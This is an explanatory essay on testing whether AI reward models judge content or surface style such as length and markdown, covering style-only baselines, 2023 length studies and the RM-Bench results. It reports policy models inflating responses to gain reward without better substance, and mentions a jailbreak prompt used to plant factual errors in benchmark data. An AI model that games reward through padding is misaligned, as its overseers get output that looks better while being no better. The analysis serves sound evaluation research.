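A classifier's ability to tell generators apart by their stylistic signatures does not show that a reward model uses those signatures, because a reward model is trained to predict preferences, not to identify generators. Suppose a classifier can tell two generators apart 97% of the time, but each wrote the better response in half of the training pairs. Always preferring one generator would give 50% accuracy, so learning their signatures would do little to help the reward model predict preferences. The signatures are more useful when one generator usually wins, as in the earlier example with headers, though even then the reward model might rely mostly on content.

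Low classifier accuracy is more informative, because a reward model is unlikely to exploit a difference that a classifier trained to find it can't detect. But the classifier has to be strong. On base models, which have had no chat training, Sun and colleagues got 66.0% accuracy with BERT, an older language model, and 87.3% with LLM2vec.

The prompt also affects how much of the signature is visible. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, accuracy was 84.7% on requests for explanations but 35.9% on requests to rewrite a given text, where the prompt fixes most of the content and structure. Testers can therefore use rewriting prompts to get responses from different generators with much less of the signature. If a reward model is accurate on a new generator's explanations but not on its rewrites, it may be relying on the signature, although good and bad rewrites may also be harder to tell apart.

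## Checking how much length and other simple cues explain

Training a classifier to identify generators shows how much style information a reward model could use. A simple style-only baseline, which uses cues such as length and headers but never the content, measures how well that information predicts the labels. If the baseline ranks responses from unseen generators nearly as well as the reward model does, the reward model's accuracy on those responses is weak evidence that it judges substance.

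### Fitting a style-only baseline

The tester first turns every response $y$ into a short list of numbers $s_1(y),\ldots,s_K(y)$, such as the logarithm of its word count, its number of headers and its share of bold text. The baseline's reward is a weighted sum of them,

$$r_{\mathrm{style}}(y) = \beta_1 s_1(y) + \cdots + \beta_K s_K(y).$$

The tester finds the weights by minimising the Bradley-Terry loss on the reward model's own training pairs. The resulting reward model has no access to content.

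The tester then freezes the baseline's weights and measures its accuracy on pairs from unseen generators, which shows whether the rule from the training data still works. It also helps to refit the weights on the new pairs, which shows whether style predicts the labels there. If the refitted baseline is accurate but the frozen one isn't, the cues now predict the labels differently, and a reward model that stays accurate can't be relying mainly on the old rule.

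Suppose the reward model scores 74% on the new pairs. If the frozen baseline scores 51%, the listed cues can't explain the reward model's score, though it may still use parts of the generator signature that aren't on the list. If the baseline scores 72%, the reward model may be following the cues, or it may be judging content in pairs where style happens to favor the same response.

The simplest baseline has one cue and needs no fitting, because it always picks the longer response. Singhal and colleagues measured its accuracy on three preference datasets on which they also trained reward models:

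| Dataset | Where the labels come from | Always pick the longer | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Human comparisons | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Stack | Upvotes on Stack Exchange answers | 59.6% | 70% |
| RLCD | Prompts asking a model for good or bad responses | 63.1% | 80% |

Always picking the longer response achieves 44% to 50% of the reward model's margin over random guessing. This doesn't show that length produced half of the margin, because the length rule and the reward model may be right on different pairs. The test pairs came from the same datasets as the training pairs, so these figures aren't direct evidence about unseen language models.

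### Splitting the pairs by agreement

To find out whether the reward model and the baseline are right on the same pairs, the tester can split the test pairs by whether the cue agrees with the label. Here is an invented case with 1,000 pairs, in 700 of which the better response is longer:

| | Better response is longer (700 pairs) | Better response is shorter (300 pairs) | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
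| Model 1 | 91% (637 right) | 34% (102 right) | 73.9% |
| Model 2 | 76% (532 right) | 69% (207 right) | 73.9% |
| Always pick the longer | 100% | 0% | 70% |

The two models have the same overall accuracy, slightly higher than the length rule's. But Model 1 mostly follows length. It picks the longer response in 835 of the 1,000 pairs, and its accuracy falls below 50% when the better response is shorter. Model 2's accuracy drops by only seven points on those pairs.

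As a crude interpretation of the gap, suppose a model picks the longer response on a share $w$ of the pairs and judges content with accuracy $q$ on the rest. Its accuracy is then $w + (1-w)q$ when the better response is longer and $(1-w)q$ when it is shorter, so the gap between the two columns is $w$. This gives a $w$ of 57% and a $q$ of 79% for Model 1, and a $w$ of 7% and a $q$ of 74% for Model 2. Real reward models probably add up cues rather than switch between them, so $w$ summarises their behaviour without describing how they work.

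The split also helps to predict what happens when the generators change. If the better response is longer in a share $\pi$ of the new pairs, and accuracy within each group stays the same, overall accuracy is

$$\mathrm{acc} = \pi\,a_{\mathrm{longer}} + (1-\pi)\,a_{\mathrm{shorter}}.$$

When $\pi$ is 30% instead of 70%, Model 1 falls to 51.1% and Model 2 only to 71.1%. If the new generators keep $\pi$ near 70%, both models appear to transfer perfectly.

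The group of pairs where the cue points the wrong way is usually smaller, so accuracy on it is less certain. With 300 pairs, the 95% margin of error is about plus or minus five points. Model 2's seven-point gap could therefore be from about 1 to 13 points, and a tester with only 50 such pairs could conclude very little. When there are several cues, the tester can split the pairs by whether the frozen style-only baseline picks the better response, leaving out pairs where it barely favors either response.

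A gap between the groups may arise because the second group is harder, so it doesn't prove that the reward model is using a shortcut. When the worse response is longer, it may contain a mistake among many plausible details, which would make the pair hard for a careful judge of content too. One check is whether human labellers also disagree more on those pairs.

*UNMASK* gives some idea of how often a split like this raises a false alarm. It applied a similar method to BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each of ten surface cues, such as a negation in the second sentence, it checked whether the classifier gave a wrong label more often when the cue pointed to that label than when the cue was absent. All ten cues looked like shortcuts for both classifiers. But when GPT-4o edited the cues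 out while trying to preserve the correct label, the predictions shifted enough to confirm only nine of the cues on BERT and six on RoBERTa. A shortage of data may explain part of the difference, since the test of one cue used only 27 distinct examples. Even so, if the agreement split shows a gap, it is better to check the cue by editing the responses.

### The length studies of 2023

Some early evidence for length bias came from plotting reward against length. *Loose lips sink ships* used a reward model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness pairs to score 4,000 responses from a fine-tuned language model. Longer responses clearly tended to get higher rewards. However, the plot pools all the responses and has no labels for their quality. The longer ones may have been better, or some prompts may bring out both long responses and high rewards.

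Singhal and colleagues dealt with the second possibility by comparing responses to the same prompt, eight at a time. The average correlation between length and reward was still 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD.

They then looked at what a policy model learned from these rewards. Starting from versions of LLaMA 7B that already followed instructions, they used reinforcement learning to raise the reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. The responses grew longer on all three datasets. To see how much of the gain in reward came from length, they sorted the responses into bins 20 tokens wide and compared average rewards before and after training within each bin:

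$$\text{gain within bins} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\left(\bar r_b^{\,\mathrm{after}} - \bar r_b^{\,\mathrm{before}}\right).$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of responses in bin $b$ from before and after training combined, and $n$ is the total number of responses. The difference between the total gain and this sum comes from the shift towards longer bins.

| Dataset | Average tokens, before and after | Total gain in reward | Gain within bins | Share within bins |
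|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100, 230 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2% |
| RLCD | 59, 94 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27% |
| Stack | 203, 257 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53% |

The WebGPT figure is striking but uncertain, because response lengths before and after training barely overlapped and few bins allowed a fair comparison. Stack had the same problem. Singhal and colleagues also tripled the penalty for drifting from the starting model, which kept the WebGPT responses shorter. The share of the reward gain within length bins was then 15% on WebGPT, 19% on RLCD and 57% on Stack, so length still accounted for most of the gain on WebGPT and RLCD. Stack may differ partly because its responses were already close to the maximum length.

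In the length-only experiment mentioned earlier, Singhal and colleagues rewarded a response for how close it came to a target length $L$,

$$r_{\mathrm{len}}(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|,$$

with $L$ set to 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. For comparison, they also sampled eight responses from the starting model and kept the longest. Simulated annotators built on OpenAI models compared the results with the starting model's ordinary responses. Each cell gives the win rate, then the average length in tokens:

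| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward | 58%, 230 | 58%, 257 | 63%, 94 |
| Length-only reward | 56%, 118 | 59%, 252 | 64%, 98 |
| Length-only reward, no penalty for drifting | 53%, 167 | 58%, 248 | 51%, 163 |
| Longest of eight | 48%, 141 | 57%, 249 | 52%, 117 |

Length bias in the evaluation can't explain this table by itself. On WebGPT and RLCD, the longest-of-eight responses were longer than those from the length-only reward, yet they won less often. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for drifting explains the difference, because it discourages repetitive padding and leaves more descriptive writing as the easiest way to reach the target length. If so, a policy model can improve under a reward that contains no information about substance, so better responses after training are poor evidence that the reward model recognises better responses.

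Singhal and colleagues also ran roughly the reverse of the agreement split. They grouped the training pairs by the gap between the rewards for the chosen and rejected responses, averaged over training, and checked how often the chosen response was longer in each group. Most gaps were close to zero, so the reward models had learned little about most pairs. The chosen response was usually the longer one when a model gave it a much higher reward than the rejected response, and overwhelmingly the shorter one when the model gave it a much lower reward.

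Two of their attempts to weaken the link between reward and length also help us interpret the tests. In the first, they discarded pairs until the longer response won exactly as often as the shorter one at every size of length difference, which puts a length-only baseline at chance on the training data. On RLCD, though, the correlation between reward and length within a prompt only fell from 0.67 to 0.62. The remaining correlation could be legitimate if the longer responses really were more helpful, but a length-only baseline at 50% still doesn't guarantee that the reward model is indifferent to length.

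In the second, they added pairs that matched a response to the given prompt with a response to a different prompt. Accuracy on RLCD stayed at 80%, while the correlation with length fell to 0.43. So these two real reward models show a milder version of the contrast between the two invented models. They are equally accurate on held-out pairs but differ in how strongly their scores correlate with length.

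These were small models by present standards, and their reward models were not very accurate. The designs have aged better than the numbers.

### Why newer reward models penalise verbosity

Fein and colleagues tested five reward models on grade-school math problems from the GSM8K dataset, where an answer key shows which response is correct. For each problem, they took one correct and one incorrect solution from 100 attempts by Llama 3.1 8B. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. They then asked Llama to rewrite the correct solutions at two to three times the length without changing the answer, and these longer versions averaged 477 words. They checked separately whether each reward model ranked the original and the longer correct solution above the incorrect one. Llama wrote all three solutions, so the reward models couldn't rank them by recognizing which language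 model wrote each one.

| Reward model | Concise correct beats incorrect | Verbose correct beats incorrect | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| Skywork V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |
| Allen AI, Llama 3.1 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |

DeBERTa shows the classic bias toward length. It can't tell right answers from wrong ones when their lengths are similar, but it does so well when the right answer is much longer that a test using only those verbose pairs would rank it first of the five models. The four newer models do worse when the right answer is made longer. Their scores fall by 7.5 to 25 points, which leaves the Allen AI model not far above guessing.

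A reader might also find 477 words on a grade-school problem tiresome, and a rewrite that adds explanation can add mistakes. Some loss of reward may therefore be fair, but here the loss was often large enough to rank a right answer below a wrong one.

Fein and colleagues attribute the change of sign to the training data. The developers of the newer models curated their preference pairs to remove the old preference for long responses, and apparently overcorrected. For example, if the labels in the 1,000 invented pairs depend on content alone, the longer response wins 700 times only because it more often has the better content. A developer who randomly discards 400 of those 700 pairs to stop length from predicting the label is left with 300 wins each for the longer and shorter responses.

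Among pairs whose two responses are equally good, the longer response won half before the cull. The developer removed four in seven of the pairs it won and none of the pairs it lost, so it now wins only 30%. A reward model that fits the balanced data well therefore learns to penalise length, giving the longer of two equally good responses a reward 0.85 lower, since $\ln(0.3/0.7) = -0.85$. If the original labels did overrate length, part of that penalty would cancel the error, and the developer would have to know how large the error was to balance the data correctly.

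The older experiments show a hint of this. When Singhal and colleagues balanced their data by length, the correlation between length and reward within a prompt fell slightly below zero on two datasets, to −0.13 on WebGPT and −0.09 on Stack.

The explanation from curated data is plausible but untested. It is consistent with the results for the three Skywork models, which share a training pipeline and all penalise verbosity despite having different base models. But DeBERTa differs from the newer models in architecture and size as well as in its data, and Fein and colleagues didn't train the same reward model with and without the curation.

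Newer reward models don't generally penalize long responses, either. In RewardBench 2, reward rose with length for all five models, with correlations of 0.61 for DeBERTa and between 0.27 and 0.47 for the rest. These figures pool different prompts, so they have the same weakness as the early plots. When Fein and colleagues compared responses to the same prompt from AlpacaEval, the correlation averaged only 0.10 in absolute value across the five models. A reward model can give higher rewards to long responses overall, hardly respond to length among responses to the same prompt, and still mark down a padded solution to a mathematics problem.

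### Style cues in the labels of RewardBench 2

A style-only baseline needs a list of cues, and a person who writes one will tend to pick familiar cues. *UNMASK* automates the search. GPT-4o reads batches of examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns as short pieces of code, such as a test for whether a response exceeds 300 words. *UNMASK* then runs the code on every example and keeps a pattern if it is significantly associated with the chosen or rejected label, with an odds ratio of at least 1.5, and if the association holds on a separate 30% of the data.

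The odds ratio is the odds of a label when the cue is present divided by the odds when it is absent. It can exaggerate how useful a cue is, so the table below also gives the share of responses that have the associated label with and without the cue. The share without the cue can be calculated from the odds ratio and the share with the cue. In most subsets, 25% of all responses are labeled chosen and 75% rejected.

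| Subset | Surface cue | Label | Odds ratio | Share with the cue | Share without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | More than 300 words | Rejected | 6.4 | 82% | 42% |
| Focus | More than three bullet points | Rejected | 6.1 | 81% | 41% |
| Safety | Apologetic language | Chosen | 25.5 | 89% | 24% |
| Math | "let me help you solve this step by step" | Chosen | 22.7 | 86% | 21% |
| Factuality | Section headers | Chosen | 2.8 | 47% | 24% |
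| Ties | Much longer than the prompt | Rejected | 2.0 | 84% | 72% |

Length is a strong cue in Focus, which tests whether a response stays on the question. A response of up to 300 words is the right one 58% of the time, compared with 18% for a longer one. The search found 163 significant patterns in that subset and 195 in Ties, where several answers are equally right, but only four in Math and three in Factuality. In the sixth subset, which tests whether responses follow precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate patterns was significant. That subset may be free of simple cues, or GPT-4o may not have proposed the right ones.

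Not all of these cues are shortcuts. The correct response to a harmful request is often a refusal, and refusals tend to contain apologies, so the cue in Safety partly reflects what the subset is meant to measure. The phrase in Math is more likely to be a shortcut, because offering to solve a problem step by step doesn't make the solution right. The phrase may be rare, since a pattern needed only five occurrences in the main part of the data to qualify.

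This part of *UNMASK* didn't involve a reward model, so its results show which cues could raise a score, not which ones any model uses. The paper nevertheless describes them as recovering known biases of reward models. The results also match earlier findings less closely than this description suggests. The paper links the length pattern in Ties to the correlation that Singhal and colleagues reported, but longer responses usually lose in Ties, whereas the reward models of 2023 favoured them.

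The paper's results on film reviews show that a cue can predict a label without having much effect on a classifier's output. Words such as "excellent" and "stupid" predicted whether a review was positive, with average odds ratios of about 5. But when GPT-4o removed such words while preserving the review's verdict, the classifier's estimated probability changed by less than one percentage point on average. The words had predicted the label because they expressed the reviewer's opinion, which the classifier could evidently detect from the rest of the text.

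The direction of the cues matters as much as their strength when interpreting a RewardBench 2 score. Long responses tend to lose in Focus and Ties, while section headers help in Factuality. A reward model with a fixed preference for long, heavily formatted responses would therefore gain on some subsets and lose on others, and these effects would partly cancel out in the overall score. Length probably contributes little to that score anyway, since the average across the whole benchmark barely moved when Fein and colleagues suppressed a length signal inside the five reward models. Subset scores are more exposed to these cues. For example, if the newer reward models' tendency to penalize padding extends beyond mathematics, it would help them in Focus whether or not they detected that a response was off topic.

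Splitting each subset by whether a simple cue points to the correct response would show more than the total score does. In the Focus subset, a tester can compute accuracy separately for prompts where the correct response is the shortest of the four and prompts where it isn't. A rule that always picks the shortest response scores 100% on the first group and 0% on the second, whereas a reward model that recognises off-topic material should do well on both.

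## Testing with style-controlled pairs: RM-Bench

When a tester splits test pairs by whether a style cue favours the better response, one group may be harder for other reasons. Style-controlled pairs largely avoid this problem. RM-Bench (Liu et al., October 2024) takes a good and a bad response to each prompt, makes three versions of each that vary in length and markdown, and compares every version of the good response with every version of the bad one. Each prompt therefore tests the reward model when style favours the good response, when it favours the bad one, and when it favours neither.

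### Making the pairs

RM-Bench has 1,327 prompts in four domains, all from existing benchmarks and datasets. GPT-4o wrote the good responses and most of the bad ones.

| Domain | Prompts | Where the bad response comes from | What separates good from bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 129 | GPT-4o inserts a factual error into its good response | Human fact-checking |
| Math | 529 | A failed attempt by GPT-4o | The known answer |
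| Code | 228 | A failed attempt by GPT-4o | Unit tests |
| Safety: harmless requests that sound alarming | 157 | GPT-4o refuses, under an over-cautious system prompt | The good response answers |
| Safety: harmful requests | 284 | An uncensored version of Llama 3.1 8B complies | The good response refuses |

To get the factual errors, Liu and colleagues used a jailbreak prompt with 23 worked examples of how to corrupt a sentence. One example adds an invented third ligament to a sentence about the knee's two cruciate ligaments. Annotators then checked that the good response was accurate and that the bad one contained the error. If either check failed, Liu and colleagues dropped the prompt.

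For math and code, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o attempt each problem several times and kept one attempt that succeeded and one that failed, so they didn't need to plant errors. They dropped prompts where all the attempts succeeded or all failed.

GPT-4o's ordinary responses are long and full of markdown, so they serve as the most elaborate of the three versions. GPT-4o then removed the markdown to produce a detailed plain-text version, and summarised that version to produce a concise one. The choice of length and markdown follows Chatbot Arena's style control. The average lengths, in tokens, show how much the versions differ:

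| Domain | Concise (good, bad) | Detailed plain text (good, bad) | Detailed markdown (good, bad) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 40, 40 | 351, 406 | 423, 489 |
| Safety | 25, 29 | 172, 183 | 385, 438 |
| Math | 319, 321 | 500, 504 | 720, 720 |
| Code | 503, 488 | 628, 623 | 664, 658 |

A detailed chat response is about nine times as long as the concise one, while a detailed code response is only a quarter longer. A reward model can therefore get the same score in both domains even though the length cue is much stronger in chat.

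### Nine comparisons and three scores

Three versions of the good response and three of the bad one give nine comparisons per prompt. Liu and colleagues arrange them in a matrix and group them by which response has the more elaborate style:

| | Bad response concise | Bad response detailed | Bad response in markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Good response concise** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Good response detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
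| **Good response in markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

If $A_{ij}$ is the accuracy in row $i$ and column $j$, the three scores are

$$\mathrm{Easy} = \frac{A_{21}+A_{31}+A_{32}}{3},\qquad \mathrm{Normal} = \frac{A_{11}+A_{22}+A_{33}}{3},\qquad \mathrm{Hard} = \frac{A_{12}+A_{13}+A_{23}}{3}.$$

The overall scores are averages over the four domains. A rule that always picks the more elaborate response, and guesses when the styles match, gets 100% on Easy, 50% on Normal and 0% on Hard, while the opposite rule gets 0%, 50% and 100%. Both average 50% across the three difficulty levels, so you can't tell from that average which style a reward model prefers. A reward model that ignores style should get about the same score on all three levels.

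Liu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a question about Schrödinger's cat and a reward model called URM-LLaMa-3-8B. A one-sentence answer that correctly says the cat illustrates quantum superposition gets a reward of 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" makes the answer wrong but only lowers the reward to 4.47. Adding a closing remark about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong answer raises its reward to 4.66, above that of the correct answer. A test that compared only the two short answers would miss this failure, because the reward model scores the correct one slightly higher.

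### Reading the scores from 2024

Of the nearly 40 reward models that Liu and colleagues tested, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B had the highest average. The table sets it beside two models with very different patterns:

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 70.1% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% | 64.8% |
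| Tulu 2.5 13B, trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 87.0% | 54.2% | 15.5% | 52.2% |

When the styles match, the Skywork model picks the right response about three times in four. Its accuracy falls by 42 points between Easy and Hard, so it also depends heavily on style. Liu and colleagues point out that its 46.6% accuracy on Hard is worse than guessing, which is a fair reason to be cautious about using the model. However, a reward model that based its scores only on style would get 0% on Hard, so content still outweighs style in almost half of those comparisons.

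The model also does much worse outside safety than its overall Hard score suggests. Its Hard accuracy is about 93% in safety, where a refusal and a harmful answer are easy to tell apart, but 33.9% in chat, 28.4% in math and 30.7% in code, an average of 31% across those three. In math, its Easy accuracy is 87.6%. If we crudely assume that a reward model either follows style or judges content in each comparison, the Easy and Hard math scores imply that this one follows style in 59% of math comparisons and judges content with about 70% accuracy in the rest.

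The Tulu model scores responses almost entirely on style. Its Normal accuracy is barely above chance, and it usually picks the more elaborate response, whether or not it is correct. This preference may partly match that of the voters who supplied its training data, but the model would be a poor judge of correctness.

SOLAR, a chat model trained with DPO, shows the reverse pattern, with lower accuracy on Easy pairs than on Hard ones. This means that it favours short or plain responses, which helps on Hard pairs because the correct response is the shorter or plainer one. Its Hard accuracy was the highest among the 20 models with the best averages, only seven of which scored above 50% on Hard.

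How well SOLAR judges correctness, apart from style, depends on the domain. In math, it scores 44.5% on Easy, 52.3% on Normal and 60.0% on Hard. It can hardly tell right from wrong when the styles match, so its Hard score comes almost entirely from its style preference. In chat, its Normal accuracy of 82.7% was the best of any model tested, so it can detect factual errors in that domain. On harmful requests, it scores 95.7% on Hard but only 46.7% on Easy, where the refusal is the more elaborate response. A developer who chose SOLAR for its Hard score would get a reward model that often prefers a brief harmful answer to a longer refusal.

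Damaging a reward model can raise Hard accuracy too. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried two ways to remove the Skywork model's preference for markdown without retraining it. One switched off ten internal features that respond to markdown. The other subtracted the full average difference between the model's activations on markdown and on plain text.

| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Easy | Normal | Hard |
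|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 88.9% | 74.9% | 47.3% |
| Ten markdown features off | 83.9% | 74.1% | 56.5% |
| Whole difference subtracted | 20.8% | 54.0% | 81.5% |

The first change looks like a real reduction in style dependence, because Hard accuracy rises, Easy accuracy falls and Normal accuracy hardly moves. The second gives by far the best Hard accuracy, but the model has lost most of its ability to recognise the better response. Normal accuracy shows how well a reward model judges content, the gap between Easy and Hard accuracy shows the direction and strength of its style preference, and Hard accuracy depends on both.

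Small differences between scores mean little. With 129 chat prompts, the 95% margin of error on chat Hard accuracy is five to nine points, depending on how strongly the three comparisons for each prompt are correlated. Published figures for the same model also differ slightly. Liu and colleagues give both 129 and 183 as the number of chat prompts, and their chat scores fit 183, whereas later papers use 129. The later scores also weight the two parts of safety by number of prompts. That probably explains why the unchanged Skywork model gets 47.3% on Hard in one paper and 46.6% in another.

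### DPO models against classifiers

Liu and colleagues also compared separately trained reward models, which they call sequence classifiers, with DPO models trained on the same data. They used four datasets and 13-billion-parameter models from the Tulu series. The DPO models had the higher average each time, by 2.0 to 5.3 points, and Liu and colleagues conclude that DPO shows promise for reward modelling. The separate scores complicate this:

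| Training data | Classifier: Easy, Normal, Hard | DPO: Easy, Normal, Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness pairs | 69.2, 61.4, 49.7 | 53.6, 63.0, 69.6 |
| Stack Exchange | 86.7, 60.3, 23.7 | 79.5, 63.0, 37.2 |
| Nectar | 61.5, 55.5, 45.4 | 86.7, 64.3, 25.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 87.0, 54.2, 15.5 | 82.8, 60.2, 29.5 |

DPO gives higher Normal accuracy on all four datasets, so these models seem to judge GPT-4o's responses slightly better. But DPO has no consistent effect on style preference. On Anthropic's pairs, the preference switches from elaborate responses to plain ones. On Nectar, a dataset of ranked chat responses, the accuracy gap between Easy and Hard grows from 16 points to 61.

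DPO's reward measures how much a response's probability under the trained model differs from its probability under a reference model. When Liu and colleagues left out the reference model, the averages fell by 6 to 14 points, and two dropped below 50%. They take this as evidence that the reference model explains DPO's advantage. However, leaving it out also penalizes length, because the reward is then the logarithm of the response's probability, which every extra token can only lower. The comparison also covers only one model lineage. DPO's implicit rewards fail badly when a tester paraphrases the responses, as the next section describes.

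A reward model that scores correctness and style separately may still fail to distinguish them. Nemotron-340B-Reward gives each response one score for correctness and another for verbosity, but its correctness scores clearly separated good responses from bad ones only in safety. In math and code, the two groups' scores largely overlapped.

### Does a better score lead to a better policy model?

Liu and colleagues compared the RM-Bench scores of the four Tulu classifiers with the math, code and safety results of policy models trained on the classifiers' rewards. Each classifier was trained on 60,000 examples, and the policy models shared the same starting model, algorithm and settings. The correlation was 0.55 (p = 0.07). For RewardBench, an older benchmark that usually pairs a response from a strong model with one from a weak model, it was 0.21 (p = 0.51).

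The paper's abstract calls the RM-Bench correlation strong, which overstates it. The correlation appears to rest on 12 points, from four reward models and three kinds of task. If those points were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.03 to 0.85, and the interval for RewardBench from −0.41 to 0.70, so the data can't establish that RM-Bench predicts better. The points also aren't independent, because each reward model supplies three of them.

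Liu and colleagues used Hard accuracy for math and safety but Normal accuracy for code, reasoning that code responses tend to share a style. That choice is reasonable, but a different one could have changed the correlation.

In a second comparison, closer to what RM-Bench measures, policy models lost less of their score on Arena-Hard-Auto, another chat benchmark, after adjustment for length and markdown if the reward models used to train them had higher Hard accuracy in chat. This would be expected if policy models pick up their reward models' style preferences, but the comparison again included only four reward models.

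Liu and colleagues warn that the correlation may not hold with other starting models or training methods. Malik and colleagues found that a reward model can work much worse in reinforcement learning when its lineage differs from the policy model's, whatever its benchmark score. Training can also go very differently with reward models that have similar scores. *R-Align* (2026) compared two, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, that performed similarly on three benchmarks, none of them RM-Bench. The reward rose steadily in both training runs, but the policy model trained with RRM-32B collapsed on tests of general ability, science, code and instruction following.

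### How scores rose in 2025 and 2026

The 2024 scores are now far behind the best ones. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, reproduce a comparison from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) in which the newer Skywork models lead:

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 8B | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% |
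| Skywork V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% |
| Skywork V2, Llama 3.1 8B, 40 million pairs | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% |

The best model has the same base as the 2024 leader, but its Hard accuracy is twice as high. Normal accuracy also rose by 22 points, so a reversed style preference like SOLAR's can't explain the gain on Hard.

The main change in training was the data. The developers curated 26 million preference pairs from a pool of 40 million, whereas the second version of the earlier Skywork dataset had about 77,000. *Skywork-Reward-V2* stresses data quality over the strength of the base model. But the base model clearly matters too, since Hard accuracy within the series ranges from 54.8% to 86.5% without the larger dataset, and even the two 8-billion-parameter models differ by 16 points.

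RM-Bench's prompts come from public sources, so such a large training set could contain some of them or close variants. That would raise scores without making the model more resistant to style. RewardBench 2 provides a partial check, since most of its prompts are new and its responses come from 20 language models as well as people. Malik and colleagues report that the V2 Llama 8B model scores 84.1% on it, against 73.1% for the 2024 leader. The improvement therefore extends beyond RM-Bench, though it is much smaller on RewardBench 2.

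This V2 model does better on RM-Bench when the right response is the more elaborate one, but it did worse on the grade-school math test by Fein and colleagues when the right solution was longer. The way the testers made the versions may explain this apparent contradiction. RM-Bench's short versions are summaries of fuller answers, while the long math solutions were expansions of answers that were already complete. A reward model that penalises both missing content and padding could produce both results.

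Reweighting the training pairs can also raise Hard accuracy without adding data. Wang, Donoway and Murfet trained a Gemma 2 9B reward model on the older Skywork dataset, then retrained it with a different weight on each pair. They chose the weights by estimating how each pair affected the losses on RM-Bench's three splits. Hard accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6%, Easy fell from 87.6% to 73.6%, and Normal fell by 1.5 points. Because they used RM-Bench to choose the weights, the gain on RM-Bench isn't an independent test of the method.

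They also tried weights that depended only on the difference in length. In a single run, Hard accuracy rose to 72.0%, but Easy accuracy fell to 46.3% and accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by 9.4 points. That Hard score is slightly above the V2 Qwen3 8B model's 70.1%, even though retraining had mostly replaced a bias toward longer responses with a bias toward shorter ones.

### What pairs from one generator can't test

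In RM-Bench, GPT-4o writes both responses in a pair, so formatting habits are much less likely to reveal which one is correct than in tests that pair responses from different models. In the math part of RewardBench, for example, the correct response often puts its final result in a LaTeX box, while the incorrect one puts it after the heading "# Answer". *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) notes that this difference favours reward models trained on GPT-4's preference data.

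But this design also hides any preference for a familiar generator. Suppose the reward adds up content $c$, style $s$ and a familiarity bonus $f$ that depends on the generator $g$. The gap between the good and bad responses is then

$$r(y^+) - r(y^-) = (c^+ - c^-) + (s^+ - s^-) + (f_{g^+} - f_{g^-}).$$

If one generator wrote both responses, the last term is zero. With matched styles, a content advantage of 0.5 is then enough to rank the pair correctly. If the bad response instead comes from a familiar generator with a bonus of 1, and the good response from an unseen generator with none, the gap becomes −0.5. The reward model then picks the wrong response, even though it could have a perfect RM-Bench score.

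GPT-4o may not be an unseen generator for many reward models. Transfer depends on whether their training data included responses or labels from GPT-4o. Liu and colleagues argue that GPT-4o's style shouldn't distort their results because none of the reward models they tested was built on it, but that doesn't rule out either kind of training data.

The 284 harmful requests are an exception to the single-generator design. For these, the good response comes from GPT-4o and the bad one from the uncensored Llama, so a reward model could use stylistic differences between the two models. It probably doesn't need to, since refusing and complying are so different. Still, high accuracy on these pairs is weak evidence of an ability to make subtle judgments of content, and it raises the overall score.

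The three versions also differ in content. Liu and colleagues told GPT-4o to remove markdown without changing the content, but the average math response shrank from 720 tokens to 500, and the average good safety response from 385 to 172. Deleting symbols is unlikely to account for all of that. In the published example about Schrödinger's cat, the markdown version of the good response describes the radioactive atom, the Geiger counter and the poison, but the plain-text version mentions none of them.

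The concise versions probably lose even more because they are summaries. A Hard comparison in chat can pair a correct 40-token answer with a 400-token answer that contains one factual error. The short answer should win if the target is correctness, but many readers might reasonably prefer the long one. Liu and colleagues describe correctness checks on the original responses, so a summary of a faulty proof could leave out the faulty step.

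Even the Normal comparisons, which are meant to cancel style out, aren't perfectly matched in length. In chat, the bad response is about 16% longer than the good one in both detailed styles, so a preference for length can lower Normal accuracy there.

RM-Bench does not deliberately vary tone or wording. In a separate test, Sun, Yu and colleagues added polite phrases to the rejected responses, and the Skywork model's accuracy fell from 65.5% to 61.0%. Liu and colleagues mention other cues that RM-Bench leaves out, including stock phrases such as "think step by step". One of their reward models strongly preferred code that came with no explanation. That preference could be mistaken for resistance to length bias.

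Liu and colleagues' method works with other generators, provided that they can produce both good and bad responses. To test whether resistance to length and markdown carries over to an unseen generator's text, a tester can have that generator write all three versions of each response, then check whether the gap between Easy and Hard is larger than it was for GPT-4o. The familiarity bonus would still cancel out, so detecting it requires pairs in which the two responses come from different generators.

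## Changing one style feature at a time

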